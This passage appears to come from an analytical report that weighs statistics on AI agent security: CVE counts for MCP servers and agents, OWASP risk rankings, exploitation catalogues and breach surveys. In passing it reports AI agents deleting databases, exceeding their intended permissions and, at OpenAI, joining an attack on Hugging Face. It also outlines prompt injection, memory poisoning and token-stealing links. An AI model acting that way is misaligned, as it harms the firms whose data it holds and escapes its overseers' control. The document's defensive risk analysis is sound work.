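The jump in 2021 came from Google examining TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning models, more closely in an audit, not from the software suddenly becoming more dangerous. Girnus and colleagues call this increase artificial. They call the growth from 2024 to 2025 structural because it appears across many kinds of product, but more people examining all of these products could also explain it. In 2025, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin included AI infrastructure for the first time, and Girnus and colleagues expect such contests to produce a surge of findings.

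Most of the 2,130 flaws have little to do with agents. Since 2018, 51.4% of the AI flaws TrendAI counted concern graphics processors and related hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. These chips run games as well as AI models, and an organisation whose agent calls a model over the internet may own none. TrendAI gives no separate 2025 figure for this category, but it forecasts 1,000 to 1,300 such flaws for 2026, a rise of 10% to 43%, which implies about 909 in 2025.

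| What is kept | CVEs in 2025 | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything TrendAI counts as AI | 2,130 | 4.42% |
| The same, without graphics and AI hardware | About 1,221 | 2.5% |
| Agentic AI | 263 | 0.55% |
| MCP servers | 95 | 0.20% |

One CVE can belong to several categories, so the last two rows may overlap. Together they contain between 263 and 358 flaws, or 0.5% to 0.7% of all CVEs. This count may be too narrow, because TrendAI puts flaws in LangFlow and Dify, which people use to build agents, among its 756 flaws in language-model tools. Adding that whole category would give at most 1,114 flaws, or 2.3% of all CVEs, but many of them are in products that are not agents.

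Reported flaws in agentic AI grew much faster than the total, from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. Those in MCP servers rose from none to 95, but MCP had existed for only about a month before 2025 began. New software gets its first flaw reports when people start using and examining it, so growth from such a low base is weak evidence about risk per deployment.

### Who finds, numbers and sorts the flaws

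Counts of MCP flaws vary between teams. TrendAI counted 95, while He, Patel and Wang (2026) counted 24 in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*. They searched CVEs from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and got 119 results, or 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries. In 72 of these, "MCP" meant something else, such as a chip-packaging method or a part of the Linux kernel. They also dropped eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed.

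TrendAI found four times as many MCP flaws as He et al. in a period two months shorter. He et al. excluded unconfirmed records and don't claim their list is complete, while TrendAI relied on a model's judgement. The true figure may therefore lie between the two.

The two counts also differ on severity. He and colleagues rate 21 of the 24 flaws they counted (87.5%) high or critical, but TrendAI's figure for MCP servers is 38.2%. Part of the gap may come from flaws with no score, which make up almost half of TrendAI's AI records. He and colleagues also rate all three flaws in Anthropic's Git server critical, but the scores The Hacker News published for two of them are below 9.0, where the critical range starts.

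The dataset is more useful for showing where the flaws arise. Poor input checking contributed to 18 of the 24 flaws, and weak access control contributed to four. Only three involved gaps in MCP's own rules, so individual projects were responsible for fixing most of them.

The number of CVEs also depends on the organisations that issue them. In February 2026, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast 43,757 CVEs for the year. By the end of April the count was 46% above the forecast, and *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised the projection for the year to 65,632. GitHub issued 4,313 CVEs in the first four months, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly by assigning them to flaws it had already published in its own database. The security company VulnCheck went from 26 to 837 by assigning CVEs to flaws that nobody else had claimed.

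Gamblin concludes that software did not become less secure at anything like this pace. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) gives a different main cause, the use of AI to write software and to search for flaws. The two explanations are compatible, because AI tools can find flaws that GitHub then numbers. Gamblin put AI-discovered flaws at under 1% of the volume up to April, but that is probably a minimum, since researchers don't have to disclose that they used AI. Of these causes, only badly written AI code would mean software contains more flaws than before. Kaspersky also found that the number of Windows users who encountered an exploit fell slightly that quarter, to its lowest in 18 months.

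A change in numbering can alter the apparent share of AI flaws. TrendAI forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026. That would be 6.4% to 8.2% of the total FIRST originally expected, but 4.3% to 5.5% of Gamblin's revised total.

CVE counts for open-source agents depend especially heavily on these practices. Socket, a company that scans software packages, notes that many projects publish flaws in GitHub's database and request a CVE later or never. OpenClaw alone received more than 200 CVEs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kaspersky, more than twice TrendAI's total for all MCP servers in 2025. Radical Notion, a website that compiles CVE records, listed 680 for OpenClaw by June. OpenClaw's maintainers may have written unusually careless code, but popularity and diligent reporting also raise the number. A rival agent with five CVEs could be safer, or it could have flaws that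 nobody has looked for.

Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports 935 flaws in AI and language-model services for the same quarter, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. If OpenClaw falls within Kaspersky's definition, it accounted for more than a fifth of them. Critical flaws rose less than fivefold, to 119, so their share roughly halved. This would be consistent with researchers searching more thoroughly and finding more minor flaws.

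Two flaws that Kaspersky describes each add one to a count of CVEs, though they differ greatly in what an attacker could do. In OpenClaw, a specially written link could make the user's interface send its access token to an attacker, who might then control the agent. In Open WebUI, an interface for chatting with models, someone with permission only to read a channel could pin and unpin its messages.

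### Experts' rankings and the OWASP records

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models. The ranking comes mainly from experts' votes. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared those votes with public records. Both lead the OWASP project that produces the list, but their analysis is not an official release.

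Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and labelled 6,639 of them. Three language models sorted the records among 20 candidate risks or marked them as outside the list. The researchers then used a statistical model to correct each category for classification errors, and ranked the risks by estimated frequency. The expert ranking came from about 29 people who scored each risk's importance.

The two rankings barely agreed. Lambros and Wilson found a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 90% interval runs from -0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no more than they would by chance.

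| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in the records | 90% interval in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| MCP tool exploitation | 7 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

Memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in what an agent stores between sessions. Its rank based on the records is very uncertain, as is that of MCP tool exploitation. The experts' uncertainty interval for MCP exploitation, 5th to 9th, overlaps with the interval from the records. For prompt injection, the experts' interval is 1st to 2nd, which doesn't overlap with the interval from the records.

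Experts may overrate these threats. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that recent reading and the previous year's list, which had prompt injection at the top, may influence voters. Researchers publish many striking demonstrations of prompt injection. The incidents collected for ROGUE-AI are consistent with this, since prompt injection was behind most of the researchers' demonstrations but very few of the real-world cases of harm.

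The records may instead lag behind the threat. Lambros and Wilson favour this explanation for MCP exploitation and memory poisoning, which are too new to have produced many records. This is plausible for MCP, since both He and colleagues and TrendAI had found few flaws by early 2026. Delay is a weaker explanation for prompt injection, which researchers have studied since 2022. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public.

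That explanation doesn't fit the data well. Lambros and Wilson call their records incidents, but 6,297 of the 6,639 (95%) come from vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Successful defence would reduce thefts but would not remove flaws from these databases.

A better explanation is that vulnerability databases suit some risks more than others. A typical entry describes a fault in a particular product that its maker can fix. A model's general tendency to follow planted instructions can't be fixed that way, and Sentry declined to treat agentjacking as a flaw it could fix. Attacks that begin with prompt injection can also be classified as something else. The Git server bugs, for example, were failures to check inputs, though an attacker would exploit them by planting text for the agent to read.

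The classification adds more doubt. One person labelled the 1,200 records used to check the models, and overrode the models' consensus on 553 of them. When Lambros and Wilson tried their method on 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, it reproduced only 26% of that group's labels. Misinformation ranks high largely because of news reports of deepfakes and similar harms, and nobody measured the classifier's accuracy on those reports.

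The experts' vote and the records also measure different things, since a risk can be important without being common. A security team might reasonably rank prompt injection first because one successful attack could expose everything the agent can reach. The records can't disprove that judgement, though the vote doesn't establish that such attacks are frequent. The incidents collected for ROGUE-AI are better evidence of harm so far than either ranking, and they give some support to the view that prompt injection gets more attention than its known victims justify. But that collection would also miss thefts that nobody noticed.

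OWASP's official list for 2026, published in August, combined the two rankings, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight. Prompt injection stayed first, and MCP exploitation didn't get its own entry. Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because a test of four language models gave no reason to reorder the results. Three of the four had already been used to help sort the records, so the test is only a limited check on whether the order depends on the choice of model. It also doesn't test whether the experts are right about the threats.

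### StackGen's claim that AI accounts for one incident in ten

StackGen, which sells software for running computer systems, analysed almost 180,000 public records. According to Channel Dive, StackGen found that AI accounted for one in ten security, privacy and operational incidents, and that AI incidents had increased sixfold in three years.

The one-in-ten figure covers much more than attacks on agents or harm they cause. An operational incident can be an ordinary outage, and the analysis also compares how quickly AI providers, payment companies and cloud services fix problems. Channel Dive gives no definition that shows whether an AI company's website going down counts as an AI incident. If it does, the figure partly measures how often such companies report outages.

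The same analysis found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. If each of the 180,000 records were one incident, a tenth would be 18,000, and the nine cases would be 0.05% of that. The comparison is rough because the nine cases cover a shorter period and leave out other kinds of agent harm. Still, a firm would be badly wrong to take the headline figure as the chance of its agent causing a disaster.

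A share of incidents also doesn't show whether AI is riskier than other software. AI that accounted for a tenth of incidents would be safer than average if it ran in a quarter of all systems, but twice as risky as average if it ran in a twentieth. The sixfold increase doesn't show whether AI became riskier, because its use also grew over those three years.

### How often attackers exploit the flaws

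CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It added 245 in 2025, bringing the total to 1,484, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). That is about one addition for every 200 CVEs published that year, although some of the additions were older flaws.

CISA's catalogue is far from complete, and its additions in 2025 were mostly high-impact flaws in products that the US government uses widely. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws newly known to be exploited in 2025, more than three times as many as CISA added. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 495 for the first half of 2026, including 28 in AI systems.

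| Software | List of exploited flaws | Newly exploited | Compared with CVEs published |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2025 | CISA | 245 | 0.5% |
| All, 2025 | VulnCheck | 884 | 1.8% |
| All, first half of 2026 | VulnCheck | 495 | 1.4% |
| AI systems, first half of 2026 | VulnCheck | 28 | Roughly 1.5% to 2.7% |
| OpenClaw, to June 2026 | CISA | 0 | 0 of 680 |

The range for AI systems is an estimate, because Garrity gives no matching number of published AI flaws. Kaspersky recorded about 94 for the last quarter of 2025 and 935 for the second quarter of 2026, with growth every quarter. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 must therefore lie between those two, so the total for the first half of 2026 is between about 1,030 and 1,870. The two companies may define AI software differently, and neither separates agents from other AI software. On this evidence, attackers exploit flaws in AI systems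 about as often as other flaws, or perhaps twice as often.

VulnCheck may also be better at detecting attacks on AI products. It runs real but deliberately vulnerable machines, which it calls canaries, to detect attacks. The canaries recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 AI flaws (36%), compared with 61 of all 495 flaws (12%). Attackers may favour AI servers that are open to the internet, or VulnCheck may have set up more canaries that run AI software.

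OpenClaw has no entries in CISA's catalogue, although 680 flaws would produce three or four at CISA's overall ratio. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full edition of Garrity's report, nevertheless names OpenClaw among the AI products that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, along with LangFlow, LiteLLM, Flowise and MCPJam Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. Only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's canaries were in CISA's catalogue.

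CISA has since added flaws in more AI products. In August 2026 it listed a LangFlow flaw with a severity score of 9.8 (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*). On 2 September it added seven flaws, including ones in LiteLLM, Starlette and the workflow tool Kestra. Starlette is a general framework for building web services in Python, and many programs that use it have nothing to do with AI, though *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) treats all three as part of a trend of attacks on AI infrastructure.

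eSecurity Planet describes earlier attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers in which criminals stole credentials, ran commands and mined cryptocurrency on the machines. Garrity saw attackers do much the same through two LangFlow flaws, neither of which was in CISA's catalogue at the time. Kaspersky reports that an organised hacking group, one of the first known to have attacked AI technology in this way, also exploited LangFlow. Attackers were using LangFlow's flaws within months of researchers demonstrating them.

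Attackers have had little time to exploit flaws in AI agents. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's list, 148 (30%) had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation. Most of OpenClaw's flaws were months old when Radical Notion counted them, so some will probably be exploited later. Comparing them with flaws in older software makes agents look safer than they may turn out to be.

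The general rate is also falling because the number of published flaws is growing faster than the number exploited. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws was 2.7% in late 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In the latest half-year, newly exploited flaws rose by 10%, while published CVEs rose by 45%. Gamblin expects that less than 1% of the CVEs GitHub and VulnCheck issue from May to December will need urgent attention, meaning they appear in CISA's catalogue or have at least a 10% estimated chance of exploitation within a month. The rate is also low for flaws found with AI. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

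The number of exploited flaws doesn't show how many victims there were, because one entry in VulnCheck's list may represent a single attack on a canary or thefts from thousands of firms. These rates also leave out attacks that don't exploit a catalogued flaw. For example, attackers could have taken a firm's data through Drift's stolen tokens or the malicious postmark-mcp even if the firm had installed every security update in CISA's catalogue.

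## How many organisations are affected, compared with other breaches

Surveys and breach records give a better idea of how many organisations suffered harm than lists of exploited flaws do. Their figures for AI seem to contradict one another, but much of the difference arises because they are shares of different things. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, found that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an agent-related incident in the past year. IBM (2026) found that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. HiddenLayer (2026), an AI security company, linked one in eight AI breaches to agents.

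Two broader sources show how common other breaches are. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses breaches of every kind. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes the official *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

| Source | Who or what it covers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | How attackers got in, and whether a third party was involved | 31% began with an exploited flaw; 48% involved a third party |
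| IBM | 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach, March 2025 to February 2026 | Breaches of AI models or applications | More than 20% |
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses, asked between August and December 2025 | Any breach or attack in the past 12 months, including failed attempts | 43% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology leaders | Agent-related security or privacy incidents, experienced or suspected | 88% |
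| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders | Share of reported AI breaches that involved agents | One in eight |

### What Verizon counts as a breach

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, combines its own investigations with records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, insurers and law enforcement agencies. It counts an event as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. If data is only damaged or made inaccessible, Verizon calls the event an "incident". By this definition, the deletion of SaaStr's database on Replit was an incident but not a breach.

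Excluding errors and misuse by insiders, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into helping the attacker, was the starting point for 16%, and stolen credentials for 13%. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand payment, appeared in 48% of breaches. Third parties were involved in 48% too, up from 30%. The two groups overlap because criminals can get in through a supplier and then use ransomware.

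Verizon defines third-party involvement much more broadly than most people would define a supply-chain attack. It includes breaches where attackers got in through a supplier's product, stole data held by a supplier, or used a supplier's access to the victim's systems. The first category covers tampered software, like the malicious LiteLLM releases, but also any flaw in software the victim bought. If the invoicing firm forgot to update its firewall and an attacker used a known flaw in it, the firewall's maker would count as a third party involved in the breach.

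Most breaches through exploited flaws fall into this group, according to Verizon. If between half and all of them do, then very roughly a fifth to a third of all breaches involved a third party in some other way. This share is a better comparison for attacks on the packages, add-ons and suppliers that agents depend on.

The broad definition may also explain some of the 18-percentage-point rise in third-party involvement, since the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose by 11 points. Part of the rise may also come from a change in Verizon's sources, because it collected more records in bulk from large extortion campaigns than in earlier years.

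None of Verizon's headline findings concerns a breach of an agent. Its findings on AI are mainly about attackers who use AI tools and employees who upload company data to unapproved AI services. Its main categories of target are servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media, so a theft through an agent would probably be filed under servers or user devices. Verizon describes the Salesloft Drift thefts as a third-party breach without mentioning agents. Its data is therefore weak evidence that breaches of agents are rare.

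### What IBM's 20% is a share of

The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, conducts IBM's yearly study of what breaches cost. The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach during the year. Its finding that a fifth had their AI breached therefore applies only to organisations that had a data breach.

The figure also covers more than agents. An AI application could be a customer chatbot or a sales-prediction program, which need not choose its own tools. Many of the breaches began in the ordinary software around the model. The most common causes in IBM's study were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%).

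IBM's "breach" of an AI system can be less serious than a breach in Verizon's sense, because it doesn't always compromise data. In the previous edition (IBM, 2025), 13% of 600 breached organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, but only 60% of these AI incidents led to compromised data. If each organisation had one such incident, about 8% of the 600 had data compromised through their AI.

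The rise from 13% to more than 20% would be hard to attribute to chance in two random samples of this size, but better detection could explain much of it. In the 2025 edition, another 8% of organisations did not know whether their AI had been breached. If all of them had been, the 2025 figure would have been 21%.

IBM's 2026 announcement leads with a different figure, that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. This figure does not measure how often agents are breached, because the victims may not have been running any AI themselves.

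### The survey behind the 88% claim

Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) bases its figure on a December 2025 survey, in which the polling firm Opinion Matters questioned 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK. They were chief information officers, chief technology officers and other senior technology staff at firms with at least 250 employees.

The 88% includes both incidents these people knew about and ones they only suspected. Gravitee's examples include agents that exposed confidential data or deleted databases, but also agents that acted on outdated or incomplete information. If the invoicing firm's agent quoted last year's prices to a customer, the firm could have answered yes even though there was no attack and no data was lost.

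In DSIT's survey, 69% of large UK businesses reported a breach or attack of any kind in a year, including unsuccessful phishing emails. If Gravitee's 88% counted only breaches of agents, a larger share of firms would have had an agent breached than reported any cyber attack to DSIT. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap makes it likely that Gravitee measured unwelcome behaviour by agents in general.

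Gravitee dropped the word "suspected" when it published results by industry in March 2026. It said that more than 90% of healthcare organisations had experienced an agent-related incident, and that over 80% of firms in all major industries had reported "AI-related security breaches and data leaks".

Other surveys show how much the wording matters. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* gives a headline figure of 54%, which combines the 18% of organisations that had a confirmed agent security incident with the 36% that had a near miss, caught before it did harm.

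The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices, published two surveys with different results within five days in April 2026. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security for agents, commissioned that survey. The second survey (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) found that 65% had agent-related incidents. The risk can't have changed that much in five days, so the difference must come from who answered and what they were asked.

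In the survey for Zenity, 53% of organisations had seen an agent exceed its intended permissions, more than the 47% that reported an incident. Some respondents may not have counted this as a security incident, or the two questions may have covered different periods. Gravitee's respondents could have counted the same kind of event as an incident.

### The survey behind the one-in-eight claim

HiddenLayer found that agents were involved in one in eight reported AI breaches. That total excludes phishing, ransomware and other breaches that didn't involve AI, so the figure doesn't support the claim that one in eight of all breaches involves agents.

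The result also rests on few cases. HiddenLayer surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year. That leaves about 172 that could have reported one, and some of those presumably had none. If each organisation that had a breach reported only one, the one in eight represents at most about 22 breaches. The sample size is also uncertain, because the report's web page, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), refers to research from more than 500 security professionals.

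IBM's figure is the share of breached organisations that had a breach of their AI, while HiddenLayer's is the share of AI breaches that involved an agent. Gravitee's 88% is not a share of either group, because its respondents did not need to have suffered a breach.

### From breached organisations to all organisations

The rate for all organisations is IBM's figure multiplied by the share of organisations that suffer a breach in a year. If that share were 10%, 100 out of 1,000 organisations would suffer a breach, and 20 of those would have a breach of their AI, or 2% of all organisations. If one in eight of those 20 involved an agent, two or three organisations would be affected, or 0.25% of the 1,000.

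The 10% is only an example. DSIT's survey has real figures, but the result depends heavily on which of them best matches the breaches IBM studied. The table uses 20% where IBM reported "more than 20%".

| Share of UK businesses affected in a year, from DSIT | Estimated share with an AI breach (20% of the first column) | Estimated share with an agent breach (one-eighth of the second column) |
|---|---|---|
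| 43%: any breach or attack, including failed attempts | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| 19%: any cyber crime | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 3%: cyber crime other than phishing | 0.6% | 0.08% |

The estimates based on 43% are too high. DSIT counts a fraudulent email received by staff as a phishing attack, and 51% of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. The result of 8.6% of all businesses is also implausible, because it would be more than a quarter of the 31% of UK businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it.

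The figure for all cyber crime has a similar problem, because 93% of victim businesses had experienced phishing crime. The 3% for other cyber crime is probably the closest match to IBM's breaches, though it may leave out some data thefts that began with a phishing email. As a rough check, about 1% of UK businesses reported a ransomware attack, which is a third of that 3%, compared with a ransomware share of 39% in IBM's study.

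Even the estimates based on 3% apply IBM's result to organisations very different from the ones IBM studied. The breaches in its study cost $4.99 million on average, while the median UK business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0. Most UK businesses are small, and small businesses are less likely to run AI applications that an attacker would want to reach. The 0.6% estimate is therefore probably too high for businesses as a whole.

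This estimate could be too low for large businesses. Ransomware attacks affected 7% of large UK businesses, compared with 1% of all businesses. If AI breaches follow the same pattern, they could be several times as common among large businesses as among businesses overall.

DSIT's figures imply that the UK has about 1.4 million businesses, so a rate of 0.08% would mean that roughly 1,000 have an agent breach each year. Kumar and colleagues found only 81 records of realised harm by generative agents worldwide since 2022, although one record can cover many victims. Either most agent breaches never become public, or the estimate is too high, or both.

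### How many organisations run agents

A breach rate across all organisations understates the risk to those that run agents, because the rest have no agents to breach. Docker's *What's holding back AI agents*, a survey of more than 800 developers and decision-makers, reports that 60% of organisations have agents in production, a third of them at an early stage. Developers are more likely than most people to work at organisations that build agents, so 60% is a poor estimate for businesses in general.

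DSIT's figure of 31% for UK businesses covers every kind of AI, including AI that a business was only considering. The share running agents in late 2025 was therefore probably far below 31%.

The risk to businesses that run agents depends on what share of all businesses they make up. If 0.08% of all businesses had an agent breach and 5% ran agents, about 1.6% of those running agents were affected. If 20% ran agents, the rate would be 0.4%. Nobody can calculate this risk with much confidence until a representative survey measures how many businesses run agents.

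The share of breached organisations reporting an AI breach rose by a little over half between the two editions of IBM's report, but AI use grew faster. According to Verizon, the share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices tripled over a similar period, from 15% to 45%. If AI breaches had grown by half while the number of users tripled, the risk per user would have roughly halved.

That calculation shows that IBM's increase is not enough evidence that AI became more dangerous to run. It is too crude to show that AI became safer, because an employee using a chatbot doesn't create the same exposure as an application connected to company data. Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), also presents the 45% as the use of unapproved AI, but the figure in the report itself includes authorised use.

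### Agents against phishing, ransomware and supply-chain breaches

The lower figures for agents in the table assume that one in eight of the AI breaches in IBM's study involved an agent, which is HiddenLayer's figure, and the higher ones assume that all of them did. The estimates for AI and agents in the last column use DSIT's 3%.

| Kind of event | Share of breaches or breached organisations | Share of all UK businesses in a year |
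|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Began 16% of breaches (Verizon) | 38% received it; 18% were victims of phishing crime (DSIT) |
| Ransomware | 48% (Verizon) or 39% (IBM) | 1% (DSIT) |
| Third-party involvement, without an exploited flaw in a product | Very roughly 20% to 33% (estimated from Verizon) | No estimate |
| Breach of an AI model or application | More than 20% (IBM) | About 0.6% (estimate) |
| Breach involving an agent | About 2.5% to 20% (estimate) | About 0.08% to 0.6% (estimate) |

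Breaches of agents are almost certainly much rarer than phishing. The highest estimate is that agent breaches affected 0.6% of businesses, while 18% were victims of phishing crime. Agent breaches are probably also rarer than ransomware. Even if every AI breach involved an agent, which is unlikely, their share would be lower than the share either Verizon or IBM found for ransomware.

Agent breaches are probably less common than ordinary supply-chain breaches, but this comparison is less certain because the estimated ranges meet at about 20% and both depend on assumptions. The categories also overlap. If criminals stole a firm's keys through LiteLLM and used them to install ransomware, the breach could count as a supply-chain attack, a ransomware attack and an agent breach.

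The estimates for agents could easily be several times too high or too low. Even for familiar attacks, large studies differ on which is most common. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that phishing was the most common way for attackers to get in for the fourth year running in IBM's study, while Verizon ranks exploited vulnerabilities first. Neither IBM nor Verizon claims to have a random sample of the world's breaches, and Verizon warns that its results may not represent all organisations.

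The true rate could be higher than these ranges if cases were missed. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found that only 26% of organisations were very confident they could prove an agent's involvement in a security or fraud incident. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding a breach report because they feared a backlash.

However, Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* found that AI was mostly speeding up familiar attacks, and that evidence of entirely new types was limited. The report draws on the security company's casework and on observations from more than 625,000 customer organisations. Its finding is consistent with a low rate of attacks that work only against agents, such as tool poisoning. It is weaker evidence that stolen tokens and malicious packages rarely affect agents, because these are familiar attacks that can also reach agents.

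Verizon's data stops in October 2025, DSIT finished its interviews in December, and IBM's study covers breaches up to February 2026, so all three miss the supply-chain campaign that reached LiteLLM in March 2026. StepSecurity found secrets from 2,186 organisations in that campaign. If each counted as a breach, the campaign would equal about a tenth of Verizon's total for a year. A single compromised component could therefore change the ranking, though it isn't known how many of the organisations were running agents.

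Accidents need a separate estimate because Verizon would not count lost data as a breach unless someone unauthorised also obtained it. Surveys about agents come closer to covering such accidents, but their results range from 18% (VentureBeat, confirmed incidents) to 88% (Gravitee, confirmed or suspected incidents). Organisations that run agents are therefore probably more likely to have an agent-related incident than the breach estimates suggest, though these surveys don't show how many incidents caused serious harm.

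## Does a developer's security protect its users?

The breach estimates treat all organisations that run agents alike, but an organisation can choose its supplier. The invoicing firm might pick the developer with the best reputation for security, hoping to be safer than average. Whether that makes it safer depends partly on which aspects of security the reputation is based on.

A developer's security can mean how well it protects its own systems, such as staff accounts, customers' stored conversations and model weights. It can also mean how safely it designs the agent product, including the permissions the agent starts with and how quickly it gets fixes, or how well the model resists manipulation, for example by instructions hidden in a ticket. A developer could protect its weights well and still sell an agent that installs any plugin without asking the user.

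OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes how the company tightened its own security. OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the new model turned out to be very capable at hacking. OpenAI responded by isolating its models more strictly, encrypting saved copies of them and monitoring their work so that staff can stop a job.

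These measures help keep thieves away from OpenAI's models and keep OpenAI's agents away from outsiders, but they do little to protect the invoicing firm directly. A thief who stole the weights would have a copy of the model but none of the firm's tokens or records. However, the thief could practise prompt injections on the copy unnoticed, which might make a later attack on the firm more likely to succeed.

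### The argument for choosing a secure developer

The argument that a secure developer's customers should come to less harm has two premises: developers with strong security suffer fewer breaches, and users are harmed mainly through the developer's systems.

Both premises concern how the developer protects its own systems. Good product design and a model that resists attacks could also protect users, but each needs separate evidence. A low success rate for prompt injection attacks, for instance, doesn't show that a developer stores its customers' conversations safely.

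### Breaches at developers and their suppliers

In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on the website where customers manage their use of OpenAI's API (the interface through which programs call its models). The attacker used a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its account the next day.

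The stolen data could include users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It did not include conversations, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details, so OpenAI did not advise anyone to replace their keys. The main danger was phishing, since a criminal could address a customer by name and quote a genuine account identifier. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the API website.

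The users lost some privacy, but the attacker gained no access to anyone's agent. OpenAI is right that its own systems were not breached, though that makes little difference to a user whose details were stolen. A developer's security therefore has to cover its choice of suppliers and how much data it gives them. OpenAI has stopped using Mixpanel and is reviewing its other suppliers.

Other breaches put users at greater risk. The thieves who took Drift's tokens could export whole sets of customer records, and the malicious release of Mistral AI's Python library could put hostile code on users' machines. Counting breaches per developer would give all three events equal weight.

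Better security plausibly leads to fewer breaches, but the public record is too short to show this for AI developers. Suppose one developer suffers a serious breach every ten years on average and another every five years. If breaches occur independently at a steady rate, the safer developer has an 82% chance of going two years without one, and the other has a 67% chance. A customer who saw no breaches in two years would therefore learn very little about which of the two they were using. As with low CVE counts, an absence of reported breaches may also mean that nobody has looked closely.

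### IBM's evidence on where the harm comes from

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), a study of breached organisations, reports similar incident rates for open-source and vendor deployments. This is some evidence that users are not harmed mainly through the developer's systems. If they were, vendor deployments should have more incidents, because a firm using a hosted service sends data to the vendor, while a firm running an open-source model on its own servers need not send any to the model's developer.

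The two most common causes that IBM found were also probably outside the developer's responsibility, at least partly. Customers were probably responsible for most of the badly configured cloud services. A compromised interface, application or plug-in could belong to the customer, another supplier or the developer itself.

Similar rates could also hide real differences. Running a model in-house removes the risk of a breach at the vendor but adds the work of securing more servers, and the two effects might cancel out. IBM also groups all vendors together. If half the vendor customers used a careful developer with a 10% incident rate and half used a careless one with a 30% rate, the group would average 20%. That average could match the open-source rate even though the choice of developer tripled a customer's risk. IBM's figures don't compare individual developers, so they can't rule this out.

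The strongest figure in IBM's study is that 92% of the organisations that reported a breach of their AI lacked proper access controls, which limit who can use a model and its data. This figure is meaningful because 40% of organisations in the study reported having access controls on AI models and data.

These two figures suggest that, among breached organisations, roughly 31% of those without such controls had a breach of their AI, compared with 4% of those with them. Out of 100 breached organisations, 60 would have no such controls and 40 would have them. About 20 of the 100 would have had a breach of their AI, and 92% of those, or about 18, would be among the 60 without controls.

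The true effect is probably smaller than this nearly eightfold difference. The organisations reported on themselves, and one that has just been breached is likely to judge that its controls were not "proper". The two figures may also come from differently worded questions. Firms with good access controls probably have better security in general, which would lower their rate even if the controls did nothing. Still, the result suggests that the customer's own practices matter a great deal, whichever developer it uses.

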